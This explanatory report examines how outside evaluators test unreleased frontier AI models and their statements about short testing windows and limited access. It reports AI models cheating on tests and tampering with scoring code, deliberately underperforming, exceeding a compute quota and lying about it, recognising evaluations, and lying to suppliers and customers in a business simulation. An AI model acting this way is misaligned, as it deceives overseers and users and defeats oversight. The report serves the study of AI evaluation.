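# Outside evaluators' public statements that they had too little time or access to test frontier AI models

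## How outside testing of unreleased AI models works

Before a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities. For some models, the company also gives access to external evaluators, organisations separate from the developer. They check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. They often test an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The testing window is the time from their first access to the end of their tests. When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card, its own report on the tests and the risks, which often summarises what the external evaluators found.

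Since 2024, several evaluators have said publicly that they had too little time with a model or too little access to it, and newspapers have reported the same complaint from unnamed testers. The company being tested largely decides who tests its model, what they test it with, and when. This raises the questions of whether making these statements harmed the evaluators and whether developers changed their practices afterwards.

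### The first tests

Outside testing of this kind started in early 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team left ARC later that year and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the test in its GPT-4 system card, in a passage that METR later quoted. ARC had tested several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further on its own examples), and it never had the version released to the public. That version could handle longer texts and solved problems better, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that no one could reliably judge the risks until ARC had tested the final model with its own fine-tuning.

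In 2024, after some people had taken METR for an auditor, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under its non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release a model. It wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access but did not have them.

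On the public evidence, METR did not routinely see new models before release, though many people in AI safety assumed at the time that it did. METR's dated list of its evaluations has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, when it reported on GPT-4o, which had been public for nearly three months. Developers made little use of other evaluators either. In the spring of 2024, the only recent case on the public record was Google DeepMind, which had given a few outside groups access to a February checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. The groups could send it prompts, read its answers and switch off its safety filters.

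After that the pace picked up. From August 2024 to September 2026 METR lists eleven evaluations in partnership with a developer.

### The evaluators and who pays them

METR measures how well a model can carry out long tasks by itself, from software engineering to AI research, because it thinks humans could lose control of systems that do this well enough. It relies on donations, and lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), several foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

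METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text used to measure model usage. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave this free access as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was also willing to accept donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI companies. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Free access is harder to give up because donors can't supply an unreleased OpenAI model.

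Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It started in 2023 under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a non-profit, and said at the time that it might later become a for-profit. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a social mission in its charter). It also took seed investment and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It is giving priority to customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents, a group that presumably overlaps with the companies whose models it tests. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argued that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work.

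SecureBio and Irregular have a narrower focus. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that OpenAI counts among the outside evaluations of its models. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking skills. OpenAI names it as a partner that runs capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a "flag" inside a target computer system. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or in credit for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result.

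Governments also test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for chemical and biological misuse, hacking, autonomous action and weak safeguards. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025 its mandate has centred on national security. Both are public bodies that do not rely on fees from developers, but they too have depended on developers for access.

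### From contract to system card

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in the summer of 2025, shows the usual order of events, and other engagements fill in the detail.

Outside testing of an unreleased model begins with a non-disclosure agreement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that every unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and that only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output. The timetable is in the most restricted class of information. An evaluator that thinks its testing period is too short can therefore complain to the developer, but it can hardly complain in public while the period could still be extended.

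The developer then gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, usually through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's software send prompts and collect answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Evaluators may get more than one version as training continues. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that assessors of its April 2025 model o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

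Part of the testing is automatic. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model succeeds at it half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, each with an estimate of how long it takes a person. METR fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate against task length and found where the curve crosses 50%. This gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

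Such a figure can mislead unless the evaluator has done elicitation, which means trying prompts, tools and settings until the model shows the most it can do. Someone also has to check how the model got its results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

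Evaluators cannot test some things from outside, so they ask the developer about them. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" with GPT-5, a set of questions for OpenAI about how far the results could be trusted. In the later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR, among other things, that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed that they were true.

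Outside evaluators give the developer their preliminary findings before they publish anything. METR shared an interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, according to a forum comment by METR staff member Lucas Sato. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August, which left little time to act on any bad news. The interim report matters most for the launch, because later findings can only affect what the developer does after it.

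The evaluator then publishes its own report, after the developer has reviewed it (OpenAI's contracts require OpenAI's written approval). METR published its report on GPT-5 the day the model came out, and OpenAI's system card has a section on METR's evaluation. Apollo Research (2024) released a paper on OpenAI's o1 alongside the system card in December 2024, with fuller explanations and additional results. METR's report on o1 appeared on 31 January 2025, almost two months after the release. Until an evaluator's report appears, readers have only the developer's summary of the evaluation.

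### What access can include

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds fuller documentation and a partial view of the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives the evaluator everything, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Each step allows more rigorous testing but also raises the risk of theft or leaks, which is the developers' main argument for limiting access. Hurel and colleagues found no common framework for deciding which level of access each test needs.

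The UK's AI Security Institute set out its own requirements in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay on its first rounds of testing. It asked for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers even harmful requests, as well as the version meant for the public. Without the helpful-only version, an evaluator may see the model refuse and miss an ability that users can still reach if they get around the refusals.

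Raw reasoning text, the working that a model writes out before its answer, became important once models began to reason at length. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Barnes gave the example of a model that spends 20,000 tokens on reasoning before it replies. Such a model could recognise one of METR's tests and decide to play down its abilities, and an evaluator who saw only the answer would not know. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) states that METR and Apollo have used the company's models' reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5.

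| What the evaluator gets | What it adds | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs only | Shows what an ordinary user could obtain | Outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 |
| A version without refusals | Separates what the model cannot do from what it declines to do | METR had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Raw reasoning text | Can reveal cheating, deliberate underperformance or awareness of the test | METR's evaluation of GPT-5 |
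| Fine-tuning | Can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss | ARC lacked it for GPT-4 |
| Internal test results and written answers | Lets the evaluator compare its results with the developer's | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Conversations with staff | Passes on what the developer knows about getting the most out of the model | The AI Security Institute asks for them before and during testing |

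In 2026 a further kind appeared, when METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for some weeks, with access to internal systems.

### Who sets the calendar

Outside evaluators have rarely had a right to test unreleased models. Developers have mostly granted access by choice, so they can also grant it late or for only a week. Providing access also takes effort from the developer. Anthropic has said that its early work with METR needed considerable scientific and engineering support from its own staff. Most importantly, the developer chooses the release date, which sets the last day on which a finding could delay or change the launch.

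Evaluators could relieve some of the time pressure by starting earlier, but developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an early checkpoint may be weaker than the public version. ARC tested such a checkpoint of GPT-4. The AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available sooner and similar enough to the final version, but it acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what counts as similar enough.

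The institute also roughly estimated how long its three tiers of tests take, though it called the scheme a work in progress. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they find something worrying, standard tests, which add manual work and some probing by experts, take another one to two weeks. The deepest tier, with full expert attacks on the model and sometimes trials with human volunteers, takes several weeks. Testing could finish within two weeks if the light tests find nothing worrying, but could otherwise take well over a month. A fixed launch date is therefore most likely to cut testing short for the models that need the most testing.

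An evaluator can prepare for testing on its own. Before it starts on a model, the AI Security Institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report, so that staff can run the experiments immediately. These plans don't include the final prompts, tools and settings, because staff can only tune them once they have the model.

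## What a short testing period does to a safety evaluation

Even a well-prepared evaluator needs time to draw out a model's full capabilities. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful projects without human help. METR wanted a small team with a few million dollars to be able to finish the work in about a month. The accompanying guide assumes that the team is already set up and has done such evaluations before. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks, although at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models under the EU's code of practice.

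### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI agent starts with the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns the result of each action. METR's protocol divides the tasks into a practice set and a test set. Staff improve the scaffold on the practice set and score the model on the test set, so that they don't tune the scaffold to the tasks they score.

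After the first practice runs, staff read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, to find out why it failed. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- Spurious failures have little to do with the model's abilities and are easy to fix. The scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, for example, or the model may refuse the task on ethical grounds.
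- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that works for one task but may cause trouble in others. A model that checks every step can run out of tokens before it finishes, but telling it to check less may hurt it elsewhere.

Staff fix the spurious failures, try to reduce the others with further training or a better scaffold, and run the practice tasks again. They repeat this until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. Then they run the test set, correct any spurious failures, and look for warning signs such as a low success rate on easy tasks. They state in their report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

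When METR tested GPT-4o in 2024, it examined how much these corrections could matter. It reviewed 152 failed runs and judged 51% of the failures spurious and 45% real. Staff then took 10 failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, rewound each to that point, and had the model retry until it took a step without this fault. When the model continued from there, four of the ten runs succeeded. METR had picked a fault that looked easy to fix, so correcting other faults might not lead to success as often.

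When time is short, evaluators mostly give up this cycle of reading, fixing and rerunning. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun failed tests. They can still find the obvious problems with basic prompts and public benchmarks. The AI Security Institute has low confidence that its quickest, automated tests show the most a model can do.

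Evaluators who skip the transcripts may also miss plain mistakes in their own tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several organisations, including a scoring bug in METR's tasks that had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a scaffold flaw that was found only after the agent's evaluation had finished. An outside evaluator who finds such a flaw after losing access can't rerun the tests until the model is public.

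Evaluators also have limited staff time, so developers aren't responsible for every case of hurried elicitation. METR spent only about one workday on elicitation for each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, although anyone can download these models and no company was about to end METR's access.

### How a rate limit can use up a week

Developers usually limit how many tokens an evaluator can use per minute. If this rate limit is low, waiting on it can take up most of the testing window, because a single run's token budget can be in the millions. METR allowed 2 million tokens a run for most of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested and 8 million for two of them.

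Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks, runs each one five times and allows 2 million tokens a run. If every run uses its full budget, the evaluation requires 200 × 5 × 2 million = 2 billion tokens. That takes about 33 hours at 1 million tokens a minute, or about 7 days at 200,000 tokens a minute.

| One pass through 200 tasks (invented example) | At 1 million tokens a minute | At 200,000 tokens a minute |
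|---|---|---|
| 1 run per task, 2 million tokens each | 7 hours | 33 hours |
| 5 runs per task, 2 million tokens each | 33 hours | 7 days |
| 5 runs per task, 8 million tokens each | 5.6 days | 28 days |

An evaluator with a week and the higher limit can read the transcripts, improve the scaffold and run everything again, perhaps twice. With the lower limit, the first pass takes the whole week, so the evaluator has to report the score from the original scaffold. The evaluator could save time by running each task only once, but METR found that results can vary a lot between runs even when the model, scaffold and task are the same.

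Many runs end before they use their full budget, which saves time, but evaluators also lose time to other problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several, including "crushingly low rate limits", API bugs that only appear after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. A rate limit can also lower the score. METR gives the example of an agent that has to wait for the model in the middle of something interactive, which expires before the model is available again. The run then counts as a failure unless someone reads the transcript.

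### Why the error usually runs one way

If a model breaks into a test computer without cheating, it has the ability to do so. Failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because it may have had a poor scaffold, too few tokens or a badly worded task. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, and better elicitation can only raise that bound.

A small number of runs also leaves a model's true success rate uncertain. Suppose a model fails a task five times out of five. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of five failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵, which only falls below 5% once *p* is above about 45%. A model that succeeds almost half the time could therefore plausibly fail all five runs. Ten failures in a row would lower that figure to about 26%. These figures apply only to the scaffold used in the test, and a better scaffold could change the result. Under METR's protocol,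 evaluators who want to show that a model is below a danger threshold should keep repeating the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it. If they can't, for example because they run out of time, they should treat the model as above the threshold.

A short testing period matters because the decision to release a model depends on an upper bound on what it can do. The developer wants to know that the model can't do something dangerous, even after release, when many more people will try to make it do so with no deadline. One remedy is to assume that the model is somewhat more capable than it appeared in testing. METR (2024) recommends such a safety margin to allow for later improvements in how people use or train the model.

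Hurried tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs and agents that changed the scoring code to report success. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to catch this, and those without time may mistake a shortcut for an ability. Charnock and colleagues expect longer testing to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

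Skipping elicitation matters more for some models than for others. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. Neither seemed to give a longer time horizon than METR's scaffolds, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A good general scaffold may therefore be enough for a model that works much like earlier ones. Skipping elicitation is riskier when a model works differently, as OpenAI's o1-preview did in 2024.

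### METR's test of o1-preview

OpenAI trained o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's system card (2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR tested until 9 September, so it had two weeks in total but only six days with o1-preview itself. OpenAI published the system card on 12 September.

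With METR's simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It struggled to use tools and to respond to what happened in the test environment. Yet it seemed better than public models at planning, writing code in a single step and proposing corrections, which suggested that the scaffold was limiting its performance.

METR then adapted the scaffold so that the agent chose among several options at each step and the o1 models advised other models. The resulting agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they seem to have fixed a poor match between o1-preview and the original scaffold.

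Many failures remained. METR judged a high proportion of them potentially fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. The adapted agent made real progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks. This was somewhat less than the best public model achieved, but a slow API made the comparison imprecise.

METR concluded that neither model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It thought a little fine-tuning, or more computing power while the model worked, would improve the results. A small amount of work had already raised the score substantially, and METR ran out of time before it found where the gains would stop. It could hardly have declared, under its own guidelines, that it knew of no easy way to improve the score.

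OpenAI's safety group rated both models low risk for autonomy. METR's scores are consistent with that rating but could not confirm it, because the rating depends on what the models can't do.

### What more time does not solve

Evaluators who start early to gain time have to test an unfinished checkpoint, which can be weaker than the final model. In OpenAI's own hacking tests of o1-preview, the near-final version, with 12 attempts at each challenge, solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional-level ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither solved any at university level. OpenAI still rated the hacking risk as low, but an evaluator who had tested only the near-final version would have missed more than a third of the high-school-level challenges that the final model could solve.

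Longer testing can give a model more time to change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that it may change so much over 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version the public gets. The American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), called the findings in their joint report on o1 a "partial assessment" at one point in time. Evaluators could avoid the problem by repeating the most important tests on the final version, but they would need access to it before release.

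When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a version of the model without refusals, the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up Codex and answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR still could not produce a reliable time horizon because the model cheated.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR's standard estimate, which counts cheating runs as failures, was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* put this estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's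 tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

More time might have helped a little, because METR could have reworded its prompts and instructions, which it believes affect how often a model cheats, and tried again. But repeating the same tests would not have settled how to count the cheating. To judge the danger, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI rather than from METR's own tests. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

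A model may also recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some wrongly. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates. If the model can draw every distinction that the evaluator can, it can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Getting it to work harder won't reveal the deception, but a more discerning evaluator might. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that current models hide their abilities successfully. It suggests that extra days help more if the evaluator spends them on better ways to detect deception than on more runs of the same tests.

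METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, however long it lasts, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

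## What evaluators said about their time and access, model by model

Since September 2024, evaluators and developers have disclosed roughly how long outside testing took for at least ten releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures are scattered across system cards and evaluators' own reports. The fullest public collection is a newsletter post, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the research for the post, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the result. Miclchen advises readers to check the original documents, which is sound advice because the post credits "Stein et al." with a sentence that appears in the paper by Charnock and colleagues. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure or quotation from this post.

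The last column sorts the statements by strength. Some evaluators only gave a date or a duration. Others also cautioned that more time or access might have changed the result, or asked for better terms, and one refused to give a verdict.

| Model, developer and release | Evaluator | Testing window | Evaluator's words | Published in | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, OpenAI, September 2024 | METR | Two weeks, six days of them with o1-preview itself | "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" | Own report | Caveat |
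| o1, OpenAI, December 2024 | American and British institutes | No length given | "Clearer conclusions could be reached with evaluations that take place over a longer period" | Own report | Caveat |
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | "a week prior to model release" | Own post and system card | Date, request |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic, February 2025 | METR | About a week* | "Most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week"* | Own report | Date |
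| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR*) | "conducted in a relatively short time" | Own report | Caveat, request |
| GPT-5, OpenAI, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks* | "took place over three weeks"* | Own report | Date |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo | Under a week | The institute "was given access" on "September 22nd"* | System card | Date |
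| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks* | "took place over two weeks"* | Own report | Date |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days* | "Testing began on 13th November and lasted 8 days"* | System card | Date |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | "Testing took place over 3 working days" | System card | Date |
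| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, February 2026 | Apollo | No length given; first checkpoint 12 days before release | "decided to not provide any formal assessment" | System card | Refusal |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days* | "from April 2nd to 9th"* | System card | Date |

METR has since evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic. METR lists these reports under June and September 2026, but the list doesn't include how long METR had to test each model.

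The figures measure different things. The seven days for GPT-4.5 are how long METR had access to the model, while the three working days for Opus 4.6 are how long the British institute spent testing. For Sonnet 4.5, the known period runs from the institute's first access to the model's release, so the testing itself must have been shorter.

### Durations without a complaint

Most evaluators stated only how long their work took, which is hard to interpret without knowing what they did in that time. METR's test of GPT-4.5 is one of the better documented. According to OpenAI's system card for the model (2025), METR ran "quick experiments" with a scaffold it had optimised for o1. The scaffold may have been a poor fit, because OpenAI had trained o1, unlike GPT-4.5, to reason at length. METR estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes.

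OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal test results. METR's own results seemed to agree with them and put GPT-4.5 somewhere between GPT-4o and o1. The comparison made METR's findings more robust, which partly made up for the short testing time, but it also made METR more reliant on the company it was checking. METR still saw promise in outside evaluations that verify a developer's internal results.

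A week of testing may have been less of a problem for GPT-4.5 than for other models, because an evaluator has less to rule out when more capable models are already public. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, and it did worse than o1 on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities.

The British institute had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6. According to its summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it spent its three working days on the narrow question of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. It found no instances of sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5.

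The institute was less sure that the model had behaved naturally. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the two older models. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, more often than either older model.

The institute listed this among its limitations. It added that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research very rarely or only when confident that nobody would notice. It did not attribute any of these limitations to the three days, though more days would have allowed more scenarios.

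The institute had tested an early snapshot, a common weakness of tests before release. According to Anthropic, the institute later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model.

### The institutes' caveats on o1

In their joint report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had tested the model during "a limited period of access" but did not say how long it lasted. They expected users to find techniques after the release that would improve the model's performance. They wrote that clearer conclusions would require more time, resources and agent designs, as well as monitoring of the model in real use.

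Staff still went twice through the cycle of practice runs, corrections and full tests that a hurried evaluator has to skip. Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the US National Security Agency helped review the transcripts of the American hacking tests.

The institutes spent some of their effort getting the early version of o1 to work. It had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

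The American institute gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. On this measure, o1 solved 45% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges of its own selection, and o1 had no lead on these. It solved 79% of the challenges at the "technical non-expert" level, where the best comparison model solved 90%, and the two tied at 46% on the next level up. More work on the agent might have shown whether o1 was weaker on the easier British challenges or still handled the tools badly.

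The institutes' error bars show how much the scores vary across tasks but, as the institutes state, not how much the results would change with a different agent design. The error bars therefore omit the uncertainty that more time would have reduced, and a reader who looks only at the charts will think the scores are more certain than the institutes did.

### METR on o3 and o4-mini

METR's best-known caveat is in its 16 April 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released that month. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*, METR described the evaluation as "conducted in a relatively short time" and said it had used only simple agent scaffolds. It expected more elicitation to raise the models' scores on its benchmarks.

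OpenAI's system card for the two models gives the length of METR's work as 15 days, while METR's report, as miclchen quotes it, gives "only three weeks". The two figures may refer to the same period, since 15 working days is three weeks. Or METR may have counted time spent on analysis or writing after its last test.

In that time, METR estimated a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from the earlier trend. METR had tested earlier checkpoints and expected more elicitation to raise the scores, so its finding that the models were ahead of the trend was fairly safe, and extra time would probably have put them further ahead.

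METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all its attempts, and much more often on some tasks than on others. One task was to make code run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts on this task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no running time.

METR could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. It noticed nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but sandbagging would not necessarily have been visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning, which METR could not have done with a few more weeks of access to the same outputs.

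According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think its results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. This is a weaker claim than saying o3 was safe. TechCrunch quotes METR as saying that capability testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

In its system card, OpenAI reported that METR worked for 15 days, but not that METR considered this short or expected higher scores with more work. OpenAI did link to METR's full report, and it mentioned "known elicitation gaps" in general terms. Developers may cut such caveats simply to save space, but people who read only the system card still don't see them.

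### What evaluators asked for

In the statements in the table, no evaluator asks for a specific number of days. They mostly ask for a different kind of access, and they word the requests so politely that they are easy to miss.

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 contain the same two sentences in their sections on METR. These state that testing a fully trained model lets outsiders give only limited safety assurances, and that stronger assurances may require testing during development, testing for sandbagging, or accounting for known elicitation gaps. The repetition suggests a settled view of this kind of testing rather than a reaction to one rushed week.

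METR and Apollo both also mentioned o3's reasoning. OpenAI reports Apollo's findings in the same system card. In one of Apollo's tests, o3 had 100 computing credits for an urgent job and an instruction not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 anyway and later told a system administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought o3 and o4-mini were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through scheming but could cause smaller harms, such as misleading a user about a mistake that left faulty code. It suggested that reasoning traces could help assess this further.

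Four months after the evaluators published their requests, OpenAI began giving METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces, starting with GPT-5. The timing is consistent with the published requests having some effect, but the evaluators may well have also asked in private, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want outsiders to find deception in its models.

### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

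Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, eight working days after the second checkpoint. The system card does not give the length of Apollo's testing. miclchen reports that, according to Apollo, the testing was shorter than the time between first access and launch.

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no instances of what it called egregious misalignment. But the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. This undermines Apollo's usual method, which is to place a model in a staged situation, give it a goal and watch whether it schemes to reach it. If the model has recognised the staging, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when it detects a test.

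Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage". Anthropic published this explanation in the system card, in a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed. The summary ends with the statement that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

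Without that last sentence, anyone could have quoted the lack of egregious misalignment as a clean result from an independent evaluator.

The refusal was a change from Apollo's earlier practice. Apollo had judged the risk from scheming to be lower for GPT-4.5 than for o1, and it had also given a conclusion on o3. In September 2025, it had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo raised the concern that these low rates might reflect the model's awareness of the test. Four months later, Apollo gave no result for Opus 4.6 because of the same concern.

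This is best read as a case where Apollo's tests had stopped working and the launch date left too little time to develop new ones. More time with the same tests would not have helped, because the model would have kept recognising them. Apollo did not say in its statement whether it had asked Anthropic for more time or whether Anthropic would have agreed.

The British institute faced a similar problem with the same model but, unlike Apollo, published its findings, with a warning that the model's awareness of the test complicated them. Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned testing in the institute's scenarios but often did in Apollo's. Both observations can be right, because the evaluators used different tests and may have had different checkpoints. The institute's approach gives readers more information, while Apollo's makes it harder for anyone to treat a weak result as reassurance. False reassurance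 seems the more serious danger when the result appears in the developer's own document.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic's card treated the refusal as "a procedural footnote" when it should have been an alarm. That is not quite fair, because the card gives Apollo's statement its own numbered section, next to the British institute's. Anthropic also wrote that it remained interested in outside testing by Apollo and others. The criticism is stronger for the card's abstract, where Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" without mentioning that one of its outside evaluators had been unable to form a view.

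The card does include other outside evidence on the model's conduct. Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending business, was mainly testing the model's abilities, but it noticed that Opus 4.6 took more worrying actions than earlier models, and more often. The model colluded on prices, lied to suppliers and told a customer that a refund was on its way when it had not sent one. Anthropic pointed out that the simulation's instructions were unusually direct in telling the model to maximise profit.

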